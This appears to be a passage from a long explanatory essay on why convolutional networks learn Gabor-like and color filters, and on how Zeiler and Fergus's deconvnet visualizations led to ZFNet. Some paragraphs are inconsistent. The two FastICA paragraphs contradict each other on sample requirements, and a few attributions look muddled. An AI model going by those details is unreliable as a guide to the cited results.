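Learning without labels can also reproduce the mixture of striped and colored filters. Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, trained filters with a competitive rule. For each image patch, the filter with the strongest response moves a little toward the patch, and one lower-ranking filter moves slightly away. Most of the resulting filters were black-and-white detectors of edges, corners and spots. The colored ones tended to be less sensitive to orientation. Grinberg and colleagues compared this division to the primate visual cortex, where a stain reveals blobs of color-sensitive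 cells among cells that respond best to oriented edges. They called the comparison metaphorical and noted that their filters look much smoother than AlexNet's.

### The same filters for different tasks

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that stripes and color blobs are so common in networks trained on photographs that researchers who get anything else suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. To test how widely useful such filters are, Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500 and trained a network much like AlexNet on each. They then copied the first layer of one network into a new network, kept that layer fixed, and trained the remaining layers on the other set of 500 classes.

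The new network did about as well as one trained entirely on those classes, whose top prediction was right for 62.5% of images. Copying the first two layers worked almost as well. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more clearly with four or more.

Part of that drop occurred because neighboring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other during training, and the upper ones couldn't relearn this with the lower ones frozen. Accuracy also fell when Yosinski and colleagues copied the first four or five layers and retrained the rest on the same classes as before, so the change of classes wasn't the only cause.

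Random halves of ImageNet are quite similar, since each contains six or seven kinds of cat. A harder test used man-made objects for one network and natural ones for the other. Accuracy then fell faster as more layers were copied, with a loss of 25% at the last layer tested, compared with 8% for the random halves.

First-layer filters are therefore general in the sense that a network can reuse them for objects that weren't in its training images. Their generality doesn't explain why training finds these filters rather than others that might be just as reusable.

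### Coarse patterns first, fine patterns later

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how similar first layers are and derived a formula for what they have in common. They didn't match up individual filters. Instead, they measured how strongly the whole layer responds to each principal component of the training patches. For a layer with K filters, they defined the energy profile as the list of numbers eᵢ given by

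eᵢ² = (1/K) × [(w₁ · uᵢ)² + (w₂ · uᵢ)² + … + (w_K · uᵢ)²]

Here w₁ to w_K are the filters, uᵢ is the i-th principal component, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each eᵢ is the layer's typical response to the i-th component. The similarity of two layers is the correlation between their profiles.

The main tests used VGG11, an eleven-layer network from the VGG family. Its filters are 3 × 3 × 3, so a profile has 27 entries. The training images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and from CelebA, a collection of faces. These are the average correlations:

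| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18, a network of another design | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Networks trained on true and on random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| The same network before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Before training, the profile is roughly flat. Afterwards it peaks at patterns of medium fineness and is low for very coarse and very fine ones. The trained profile is nearly the same whether the labels are true or random. This is surprising because a network with random labels has to memorize an arbitrary class for each image, so no filter can be especially good for recognizing its classes.

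To explain this, Chowers and Weiss analyzed a much simpler network, with one layer of filters, no ReLU, and an output that just averages all the responses. Training then acts on each principal component separately. If v is the weight that the average filter gives to component i, each training step changes it to

v + η(bᵢ − λᵢ²v)

where η is the size of the training steps, λᵢ is the typical amount of the component in the training patches, and bᵢ measures how the component varies with the labels. Starting from zero, the weight after t steps is

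v = bᵢ × [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ²

In real photographs, Chowers and Weiss found almost no correlation between any single component and the labels. A finite set of images still has some by chance, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ. Putting this in place of bᵢ gives

eᵢ = c × [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

where c is the same for all components. (The full formula has another term for the random starting weights, which becomes negligible if they are small.) Nothing in the formula depends on what the labels mean, so true and random labels should give the same profile.

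A made-up example with three components, η = 0.01 and c = 1 shows how the profile develops:

| Component | λᵢ | eᵢ after 1 step | eᵢ after 50 steps | eᵢ after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Fine | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 2.00 |

At first, the layer amplifies the coarse component most because photographs contain so much of it. After 50 steps, it amplifies the medium component more than the coarse one, which produces the hump seen in real networks. With unlimited training, eᵢ approaches c/λᵢ. This limit is called whitening. The layer amplifies components more the rarer they are in photographs, and outputs at different positions become uncorrelated.

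Real networks remove only part of the correlation between pixels. In the photographs, pixels ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5. Random filters leave this almost unchanged, and learned filters reduce it to about 0.2.

The chance correlations are proportional to λᵢ only on average, but the proof treats them as exactly proportional. Individual correlations scatter around that average by about three quarters of its size, however many images there are. The formula is therefore better understood as a typical profile than as an exact prediction, and the main evidence for it is how well it fits real networks.

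Its correlation with the real profiles averages 0.90 for five ImageNet networks, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with 0.1 for untrained filters. Chowers and Weiss chose t to get the best fit, so some agreement was expected.

Their experiments on altered data provide stronger evidence. They relabeled CIFAR-10 so that an image's class depended on how much of one component it contained. This broke the assumption about labels, and the correlation between the profiles for true and random labels fell to about 0. When they instead amplified one component in every patch, the profile changed as the formula predicts.

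The formula may also help explain the color filters. Color varies less than brightness in most photographs, so a layer that partly whitens its input will amplify color. Fine color detail is weaker still, and training may end before the filters learn it. That would fit the coarse, blob-like look of many color filters in AlexNet. Chowers and Weiss discuss fineness but not color, so this explanation is only a plausible extension of their result.

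### Why edges and not waves

An energy profile doesn't show whether a layer contains edge detectors. Take two filters for a row of four pixels, one for an edge on the left and one for an edge on the right:

1 −1 0 0

0 0 1 −1

Now replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by 1.41 (the square root of 2):

0.7 −0.7 0.7 −0.7

0.7 −0.7 −0.7 0.7

The new filters spread across the whole row and no longer pick out an edge in one place. But if the old filters respond to a pattern with a and b, the new ones respond with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The squares of these responses also add up to a² + b², so both pairs of filters have the same energy profile.

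This is a small case of the rotations that Eichhorn and colleagues described. Chowers and Weiss consider it an advantage that their measure ignores rotations, because layers that differ only by a rotation carry the same information. But this also means that their formula fits a layer of neat stripes and a layer of shapeless mixtures equally well. The random-label result has the same limitation. It shows that the balance between coarse and fine patterns hardly depends on the labels, but networks trained on random labels could have that balance without having learned any recognizable stripes.

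Something else must select the rotation, and Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) suggest in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that it is the non-Gaussian structure of photographs. They followed AlexNet and two other networks during training on ImageNet, applied the first-layer filters to patches of photographs and calculated the excess kurtosis of the outputs, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution. It began near zero because adding up many pixels with random weights gives a nearly Gaussian result. It rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, then leveled off. In snapshots of AlexNet's filters, rough Gabor patterns form during the same period and sharpen over the rest of training.

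ICA searches for components with high kurtosis, so Ricci and colleagues propose it as a simplified model of how networks learn features. The timing supports them only weakly, because edge detectors have high-kurtosis outputs whatever caused them to form, so the two would appear together anyway. AlexNet is also trained only to classify correctly, and nobody has shown why that should push its filters toward non-Gaussian outputs.

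Their theorems concern ICA itself, on artificial data with d input values and one hidden non-Gaussian direction. FastICA, the most popular ICA program, needs a number of samples that grows as d⁴, so doubling d multiplies the requirement by 16. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, needs only about d² samples if the experimenter smooths the objective in a way that suits the data. Whitening adds to the difficulty by removing the pairwise correlations that could have revealed the hidden direction. The program must then search for a long time before making any progress.

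FastICA, an algorithm that searches for non-Gaussian directions in data, found one in ImageNet patches with about d² samples, where d is the number of input dimensions, because photographs are so strongly non-Gaussian. A similar search might explain why AlexNet's striped filters take a thousand training steps to appear, though the theorems about this search don't cover networks that learn from labels.

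The accounts by Chowers and Weiss and by Ricci and colleagues are compatible. Pairwise correlations between pixels determine how strongly the layer as a whole responds to coarse and fine patterns. More complicated structure, such as the alignment of many pixels along an edge, could then determine how the individual filters divide up that response. ICA uses the pairwise correlations first, to whiten the images, and then uses the more complicated structure to choose a rotation. A network would have to whiten and rotate at the same time, and it only partly whitens.

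### Whether the filters help recognition

A simpler explanation is that networks learn these filters because the filters help them recognize objects. Fine detail in photographs is often noise, and very coarse patterns often come from the lighting, so it makes sense for the filters to respond mainly to patterns of intermediate size.

Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, accuracy was almost the same as with a trained first layer, because later layers learned to compensate. They concluded that the consistent profile of learned first-layer filters comes from the statistics of photographs and from gradient descent, and that a different search method need not produce it.

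In 2014, by contrast, Yosinski and colleagues found that the accuracy of an AlexNet-like network on ImageNet fell when the first layer had random filters, fell further with two random layers, and was close to chance with three. The network with three random layers failed to train at all, though they said that better training settings might help.

Differences in network design probably explain much of the disagreement. VGG's first layer computes 64 responses at every pixel, while AlexNet's computes 96 at every fourth pixel in each direction, or six per pixel. VGG's later layers can therefore recover almost anything about the image from random filters, while AlexNet's receive much less information. CIFAR-10 is also a far easier task than ImageNet. Freezing AlexNet's first layer at several different strides would help separate these causes.

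The label-free filters of Grinberg and colleagues support the same conclusion. A network with a single layer of these filters below the classifier had an error of 23.4% on CIFAR-10, against 22.6% for a similar network trained on labels throughout. This small difference became considerable on a harder task, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, where the top-5 errors were 70.0% and 62.6% respectively.

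The strong claim that networks have edge and color filters because recognition requires them is therefore wrong. Despite the CIFAR-10 result, though, the first layer's filters do matter in a network like AlexNet, and training on labels seems to improve on what the statistics of photographs alone would provide.

### Later layers and newer networks

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, give an explanation that depends on neither labels nor photographs. When a wave passes through a convolutional filter, its strength and position can change, but its spacing and direction stay the same. Waves are therefore the natural building blocks of convolution. A filter covers only a small area, and a wave restricted to a small area is a Gabor filter. This applies to every convolutional layer, so they predicted that the grids of weights in later layers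 would also look like Gabor filters.

Researchers fitted a Gabor-like formula to the filters of AlexNet and two other networks. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later layers. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect Gabor filter produces an error of 0.04. The fit describes a filter's weights on the layer below, not the patterns in a photograph that activate it.

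The good fit is less impressive because most of AlexNet's later filters are only 3 × 3, and a formula with several adjustable numbers can come close to many grids of nine weights. Hadji and Wildes didn't report how well the formula fits untrained filters. Their argument about waves also holds for a network with random filters, so it doesn't explain why training moves the filters away from their random start. They cite a 1986 simulation by Ralph Linsker in which oriented filters emerged from random noise, so a network's arrangement can evidently contribute. But it can't be the only cause, because altering the photographs alters the filters, as the experiments by Chowers and Weiss and the earlier ones with shuffled colors showed.

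Recurring shapes also appear in more recent networks. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari studied ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, where each 7 × 7 filter slides over a single feature map and a separate step mixes the maps. Earlier work by Babaiee and others had reduced the network's thousands of filters to eight types. Four are slightly blurred versions of the two-weight edge filter 1, −1, pointing up, down, left and right. Two are broader edge detectors, one sharpens, and one blurs. None of the types is diagonal, but the network can detect a diagonal edge by combining horizontal and vertical responses.

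Lindeberg and colleagues replaced each filter with a mathematically ideal version of its type, built from a Gaussian blur and simple differences between neighboring pixels. They froze these filters and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. The network's top guess was correct for 82.5% of images, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary version. Of the 6,624 filters, 4,176 performed blurring.

So the exact weights matter very little in this network. The type of each filter might still matter a good deal, because Lindeberg and colleagues copied the types from a trained network.

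## How a deconvnet projects a feature back to pixels

Above AlexNet's first layer, no single set of pixel weights describes how a unit responds to every image. Zeiler and Fergus's procedure instead starts with one strong response to one photograph and works back, layer by layer, to a picture of the pattern that caused it. They took most of its parts from networks that they and others had built in 2010 and 2011 to learn features from unlabeled images.

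### Networks that turn features into pixels

An ordinary convolutional network starts from an image and computes feature maps. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described a network that starts from feature maps and computes an image. Each map gives the amount of one filter to place at each position, and the image is the sum of all these copies. For a grayscale image y, training looks for the maps z₁, z₂, … and filters f₁, f₂, … that minimize

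C = (λ/2) Σ [y − (z₁ ∗ f₁ + z₂ ∗ f₂ + …)]² + Σ |z|

Here z₁ ∗ f₁ means a copy of filter f₁ at every position, multiplied by the value of map z₁ there. The first sum is the squared error over all pixels. The second sum covers every entry of every map and favors maps that are mostly zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Olshausen and Field made a similar trade-off in 1996, but for small separate patches instead of whole images. Finding an image's maps means undoing a convolution, which engineers call deconvolution, hence the network's name.

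A second layer uses the first layer's maps as its image, and a third uses the second's. Projecting a feature down to the pixels takes only multiplication and addition, so every feature has one fixed picture. When Zeiler and colleagues trained a network on city photographs, the first layer learned stripes, mainly vertical and horizontal. The second learned corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third learned boxes and groups of parallel lines.

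If each filter could produce only one fixed picture, a T-junction with its stem slightly further left would need its own filter, and there are far too many such variants to store. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) solved this by adding max pooling and recording the position of each maximum as a "switch". During projection back to pixels, an unpooling step puts each value back at its recorded position and fills the other positions with zeros. The switches differ from image to image, so one filter can produce many versions of a pattern.

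To show what a filter had learned, Zeiler and colleagues found its largest response across their 3,060 training images and projected it down to pixels, using that image's switches. For some filters they showed the 25 strongest responses. They also tried altering the switches. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling region blurred the reconstructed images, and always putting it at the center made them jittery. Both changes lowered recognition accuracy.

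Most of the visualization method therefore existed two years before Zeiler and Fergus applied it to a network like AlexNet. Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), presents the 2010 and 2011 networks and the 2013 pictures as parts of one line of research. The important change in 2013 was that Zeiler and Fergus no longer trained the deconvnet. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on labeled photographs, then attached a deconvnet that used the same filters in reverse.

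After this change, training no longer ensured that the downward path would produce something close to the original image. The earlier networks learned their filters by reconstructing images, whereas AlexNet learned its filters only to classify them. Hadji and Wildes (2018) point out in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* that running a convolution's filters in reverse is not guaranteed to undo the convolution.

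### The procedure on five pixels

A row of five pixels with values 0, 2, 5, 5 and 9 can illustrate every step. The filter has weights −1 and 1, so it measures how much brighter each pixel is than the one to its left. Pooling keeps the larger response in each pair. This example projects the second pooled unit back to pixels.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 2, 5, 5, 9 |
| Apply the filter | 2, 3, 0, 4 |
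| Apply ReLU | 2, 3, 0, 4 |
| Pool in pairs | 3, 4 |
| Record the switches | second of the pair, second of the pair |
| Set all pooled units but the chosen one to zero | 0, 4 |
| Unpool | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Rectify (apply ReLU again) | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Apply the transposed filter | 0, 0, 0, −4, 4 |

In the last step, the deconvnet multiplies the filter by each response and adds the result to the pixels that the response came from. The fourth response is 4 and came from pixels four and five, so the deconvnet adds 4 × (−1) to pixel four and 4 × 1 to pixel five. Sliding the reversed filter (1, −1) over the responses, with a zero added at each end, gives the same result. This is why Zeiler and Fergus describe the step as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

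The result shows an edge, dark on the left and light on the right, at the position that pooling selected. The original pixel values there were 5 and 9, and the projection keeps only which of the two is brighter, not their values or the difference between them. Passing −4 and 4 back through the filter as pixel values gives a response of 8 instead of 4, so the projection isn't an exact inverse. The wrong scale doesn't matter in a picture, because the values have to be rescaled for display anyway.

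The rectifying step changed nothing here, but it matters in deeper networks. If we add a second layer with one filter, again with the weights −1 and 1, its response to the pooled row 3, 4 is −3 + 4 = 1. The second edge excites this unit and the first suppresses it. To project the response, the transposed filter first writes −1, 1 into the pooled row, and unpooling turns this into 0, −1, 0, 1. Rectifying replaces the −1 with zero, so the final picture is 0, 0, 0, −1, 1 and contains only the edge that excited the unit.

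Without rectification, the picture would be 0, 1, −1, −1, 1, which also shows the suppressing edge, with light and dark reversed. Zeiler and Fergus rectify because the network's own feature maps never contain negative values, and they wanted the reconstructed maps to have none either. In the 2014 version of their paper, they report trying an alternative that keeps a value wherever the original response was positive, as an ordinary gradient calculation does. The resulting pictures were much less clear. In the example, this alternative would keep the −1. Rectified pictures can therefore be clearer partly because they leave out the patterns that suppress a unit's response.

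A real network has many filters per layer, so there is more to keep track of, but the steps are the same. A single response in layer five adds one copy of its filter to the feature maps of layer four. Many units there now have values above zero, and each adds a copy of its own filter to layer three. The pattern keeps spreading until it reaches the red, green and blue pixel values. The deconvnet skips the step in AlexNet that scales responses down when other filters respond strongly at the same place. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that skipping it made little difference to the pictures.

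### Why each picture belongs to one photograph

If the row of pixels is changed to 0, 2, 5, 9, 9, the last step up in brightness comes one pixel earlier. The filter's responses are now 2, 3, 4, 0, and the pooled row is still 3, 4. But the second switch now points to the first response in its pair, so projecting the second pooled unit gives 0, 0, −4, 4, 0. The unit's response is the same as before, but its projection is different because the edge has moved.

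A projection depends on the photograph only through the switches and the size of the starting response, and the size only changes the projection's overall contrast. A first-layer response has no pooling beneath it, so its projection is always a copy of the filter. From the second layer up, a feature's projection varies from one photograph to another because the switches do.

This makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the unit and how much from the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the switches from one photograph and projected the most active unit, then a random unit, then a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deepest layers. A recognizable dog's face in a projection from a deep layer is therefore weak evidence on its own that the unit detects dogs' faces. The search through the photographs provides separate evidence, by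 showing that a photograph of a dog produced one of the unit's strongest responses.

Zeiler and Fergus searched the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not trained on, for the nine strongest responses of each feature map. They projected each response separately and printed the nine resulting pictures as a block, next to a matching block of the nine photo patches that had caused the responses.

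The nine pictures show how much a pattern can vary and still strongly excite the same feature map. An earlier technique, from 2009, adjusts an image until a unit responds as strongly as possible, but it produces only one image and doesn't show what else would excite the unit nearly as much. A 2010 extension used a quadratic approximation to estimate how quickly the response falls off around that image. Zeiler and Fergus argued that this approximation is poor in the higher layers, where the patterns that excite a unit vary in very complicated ways.

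The patches serve as a check on the projections. They usually vary more, because a patch contains everything in that part of the photograph, while a projection is meant to contain only the structure that excited the unit.

### From corners to whole objects

The published pictures show a modified version of AlexNet, with smaller, more closely spaced filters in the first layer and no division between two GPUs. Its filter sizes and strides give each unit a receptive field 27 pixels wide in layer two, 75 in layer three, 107 in layer four and 139 in layer five, out of an image 224 pixels wide.

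In layer two, Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and other combinations of edges and colors. Feature maps in layer three responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and one responded to printed text. Maps in layer four were more specific to classes of object, and one responded to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. The projections from the dog map exaggerated the eyes and noses. In layer five, the pictures showed entire objects, including keyboards and dogs, in a wide range of poses.

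The nine patches for one feature map in layer five had little in common because their foreground objects were all different. The deconvnet projections left out those objects and showed the grass behind them, which suggests that the map responded to grass. This might not have been clear from the patches alone.

People still judge by eye that the map responds to grass. It might instead respond to green areas in general or to any fine vertical texture, and nine pictures of grass aren't enough to tell which. Showing the network gray grass, green carpet and brown reeds would help. Hadji and Wildes consider this subjectivity a major limitation of visualization in general, because the people who invent a method usually also interpret its pictures.

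In their survey of visualization methods, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) applied a deconvnet to CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They describe a similar progression, from small edges and corners through textures to nearly whole objects. This is only slight confirmation, because they show two units per layer and their descriptions follow those of Zeiler and Fergus almost word for word.

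### What the figure leaves out

Zeiler and Fergus chose the feature maps in their figure at random rather than picking the ones that were easiest to interpret, but they showed only the nine strongest responses from each map. A feature map in layer five has 13 × 13 = 169 units, so 50,000 photographs produce about 8.5 million responses per map.

The strong grouping within each block of nine therefore describes only a map's strongest responses. A map whose top nine patches all show dogs' faces might respond nearly as strongly to car wheels, and the figure would look the same. The figure also can't show how often the map responds moderately to other things, though the layers above receive those responses too. Patches sampled from the middle of the range would have shown some of these moderate responses.

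In the 2014 version, Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge that each picture shows a single response, not the joint activity of a layer. This is a limitation because a network uses more than one unit to recognize a dog. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by projecting all of a layer's responses to an image at once. It compares a retrained AlexNet with a VGG network with 16 weight layers.

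Whole-layer projections from the low layers showed most of the photograph. In higher layers, the background gradually faded and the parts most useful for classification remained. For a photograph labeled "mousetrap", the projection from VGG's last layer kept the head of a mouse, presumably because mice and mousetraps often appear together. AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the background than VGG's did, and Yu and colleagues believed this background often disturbed AlexNet's predictions.

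They supported the comparison by measuring the share of responses equal to zero, which doesn't require interpreting a picture. This share generally rose from the low layers to the high ones in both networks, and VGG's high layers had more zeros than AlexNet's. This fits the idea that the high layers discard more of the image, but it doesn't show that the discarded part is background.

### Measuring the progression with simple classifiers

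Zeiler and Fergus also tested numerically whether higher layers represent objects better. They kept the layers they had trained on ImageNet fixed and trained a linear classifier on one layer's responses to recognize the objects in another collection of photographs. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the responses. It can't build complicated features of its own, so it does well only if the layer has already made the classes easy to separate.

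The test used Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, collections with roughly 100 and 250 kinds of object. The classifiers trained on 30 images per class from the first and 60 per class from the second. A few of the photographs also appeared in ImageNet, 44 from Caltech-101 and 243 from Caltech-256, so Zeiler and Fergus removed these from the ImageNet training set and trained the network again. These are the percentages of test images that the classifiers got right:

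| Layer supplying the responses | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

Layer seven is the last layer before the output. Its result on Caltech-101 was within the margin of error of layer five's, but it did clearly better on Caltech-256, which has more classes.

A higher layer can't contain any information about an image that the layers below it lack. The rise in accuracy must therefore come from how the information is arranged, which is good evidence that the layers progressively sort images by kind of object. Training on ImageNet also contributed much of the accuracy. When Zeiler and Fergus trained the entire network on Caltech-101 alone, it reached only 46.5%, hardly more than a linear classifier achieved with first-layer responses from the ImageNet network.

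The test doesn't confirm the names they gave to the features. Accuracy could rise in the same way if layer three responded to something other than textures, or if the units in layer four were useful only in combination and none had a recognizable meaning by itself.

### Shifting, enlarging and rotating the image

The pictures from layer five suggested that its units respond to an object in many positions and poses. Zeiler and Fergus tested this more directly with five photographs. They moved each one up or down, changed its size, and rotated it, by steadily larger amounts. After each change, they measured the distance between a layer's responses to the altered photograph and to the original. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the layer's units.

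Small changes had a large effect on the first layer and a much smaller one on layer seven. An example shows why the first layer is so sensitive. If an edge moves by one pixel, a feature map might change from 4, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 4, 0, 0. The distance between these two maps is 5.7, which is more than the distance of 4 that would result from deleting the edge and leaving the map blank. After pooling in pairs, the original and shifted maps both become 4, 0, so the distance between them is zero.

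In layer seven, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the amount of shifting or scaling, and the network's probability for the correct class stayed fairly stable. But as the photograph was rotated, the network generally stopped identifying the correct class, unless the object looked similar after rotation. Zeiler and Fergus give the example of an entertainment center, a piece of furniture for a television.

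This difference is expected from the network's design and training. Filters slide across the image and pooling reduces the effect of small movements, but no part of the network does the same for rotation. Training also used shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph but no rotated ones. The test used only five photographs, so it illustrates the network's stability but doesn't measure it in general. Zeiler and Fergus left the test out of the 2014 version.

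### When the layers settle

The deconvnet can also show how features develop during training. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 70 epochs, or passes through the training set, and saved it at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64. For a random selection of feature maps in each layer, they projected each map's strongest response to any training image back to pixels at each of these points.

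The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, but those for the upper layers took shape only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that such networks need to train until they fully converge, because stopping early would leave the upper layers unfinished even when the first layer looks complete.

The early settling agrees with the later measurements by Ricci and colleagues, in which the kurtosis of AlexNet's first-layer outputs leveled off after roughly 10,000 steps. That is about one epoch for Zeiler and Fergus, who used 128 images per step.

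It is less certain when the features in the upper layers settled. The picture for a feature map often jumps from one epoch to the next because a different training image now activates it most strongly, even if the map has changed only a little. A projection from layer five also passes through all the filters below it, so it changes whenever they do. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the error on held-out images stopped improving, so the features might have settled earlier or later on a different schedule.

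## How the pictures led to a redesign of AlexNet's first layers

Zeiler and Fergus trained a copy of AlexNet with exactly the 2012 layout, and its error came within 0.1 percentage points of the published figure. They then plotted its first-layer filters and visualized its second layer with the deconvnet. The pictures led them to change both layers, and the new network made fewer errors. It is hard to tell how much the changes prompted by the pictures contributed to the improvement, because several other things changed at the same time.

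### Faults in the first two layers

Most of AlexNet's first-layer filters had either very fine or very broad patterns, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus called some of the others "dead", apparently because they showed no clear pattern. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artifacts, which are false patterns that appear when a network samples a fine pattern too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the artifacts on the first layer's stride of 4.

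Zeiler and Fergus judged all of this by eye. They give no count of dead filters, and any count would depend on the brightness scale used to draw the tiles. They also didn't measure the gap at medium spatial frequencies. A real gap would be unusual, since the layers that Chowers and Weiss later measured mostly responded best to those frequencies.

Zeiler and Fergus found another fault while training their own network. A few first-layer filters grew much stronger than the rest, and one dominated the layer. To prevent this, they capped each convolutional filter's root mean square (the square root of its average squared weight) at 0.1. If a filter reached 0.4, for example, they would divide all its weights by four, which keeps its pattern but reduces its responses to a quarter. They considered the cap crucial, especially in the first layer, where the pixel values run from about −128 to 128. They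 don't report the error of a network trained without it.

### Stripes sampled every four pixels

Vertical stripes 5 pixels apart have a frequency of 0.2 cycles per pixel. If a filter slides over them one pixel at a time, its response also rises and falls every 5 pixels. The table compares this response with one that rises and falls every 20 pixels. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Position in pixels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
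|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes 5 pixels apart | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 |
| Stripes 20 pixels apart | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 |

A layer with a stride of 4 computes only the responses at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, where the two rows are identical, so the fine stripes look like stripes 20 pixels apart in its feature map. A layer with a stride of 2 computes every column in the table, so the two patterns stay distinct.

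A layer can record the spacing of stripes correctly only if they are more than two strides apart, which is 8 pixels for a stride of 4 and 4 pixels for a stride of 2. The Gabor filter worked out earlier has stripes 6 pixels apart, which is too close together for AlexNet's stride of 4. Its responses to matching stripes would seem to repeat every 12 pixels.

A filter tuned to fine stripes still responds strongly somewhere in the area, so the second layer can detect that the stripes are present, even though it receives false information about how they line up from one position to the next. This may be why AlexNet worked so well despite the fault.

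Some of the artifacts could also have come from the deconvnet, which projects a response by laying down copies of the first-layer filters one stride apart. With filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4 pixels, three copies can overlap at most pixels along a row but only two at every fourth pixel. This unevenness can leave a grid in the picture even if the network's own responses are smooth. With filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2 pixels, the overlap alternates between four and three copies, which makes a finer and fainter grid. The second-layer pictures of the new network had no visible artifacts, but part of that improvement may come from the more even overlap rather than from a better network.

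### The new design and its error rates

Besides reducing the first layer's filter size and stride, Zeiler and Fergus gave the second layer a stride of 2, which kept the later feature maps about the same size as in the original AlexNet. The deconvnet pictures described earlier come from this modified network, which later papers call ZFNet or ZF.

| | AlexNet | ZFNet |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | 96, each 11 × 11 | 96, each 7 × 7 |
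| First-layer stride | 4 | 2 |
| Size of first-layer feature maps | 55 × 55 | 110 × 110 |
| Second-layer stride | 1 | 2 |
| Size of second-layer feature maps | 27 × 27 | 26 × 26 |
| Later convolutional layers | partly divided between two GPUs | undivided |
| Cap on filter strength | none | root mean square of 0.1 |

The redesigned first layer has 14,112 weights instead of AlexNet's 34,848, but it computes four times as many responses. It therefore needs about 171 million multiplications per image, up from 105 million.

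These are the error rates on ImageNet's validation photographs, in percent. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is wrong.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet, copy by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| ZFNet | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| ZFNet with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
| Five AlexNets combined | 38.1 | 16.4 |
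| Five ZFNets combined | 36.7 | 15.3 |
| Five ZFNets and the larger version combined | 36.0 | 14.7 |

On the test photographs, the six combined networks had a top-5 error of 14.8%, the best published result at the time.

The redesign lowered the top-5 error of a single network by 1.6 points. This is unlikely to be chance, since the copy of AlexNet differed from the original by only 0.1 points. ZFNet's top-1 error also fell on the photographs it had trained on, from 35.1% to 33.1%, almost the same drop as on the validation photographs. So the new network seems to have improved by fitting photographs better in general rather than by memorizing less, as one would expect if its first layers passed on more information.

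Zeiler and Fergus credited the smaller filter size and stride for the more distinctive first-layer filters and the drop in dead ones. But their network also had the cap, which AlexNet lacked, so the cap may explain some of the difference.

### Separating the changes

One possible cause of the lower error is that ZFNet wasn't divided between two GPUs. (Zeiler and Fergus describe this as a change to layers 3, 4 and 5, although AlexNet's third layer already drew on both halves.) Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Roots*, report that an undivided AlexNet has more than twice as many connection weights as the original but a top-5 error about one point higher, which suggests that the denser connections increased the error. But on images shrunk to 128 pixels, removing the division from a close copy of AlexNet raised its top-1 accuracy by 1.6 points.

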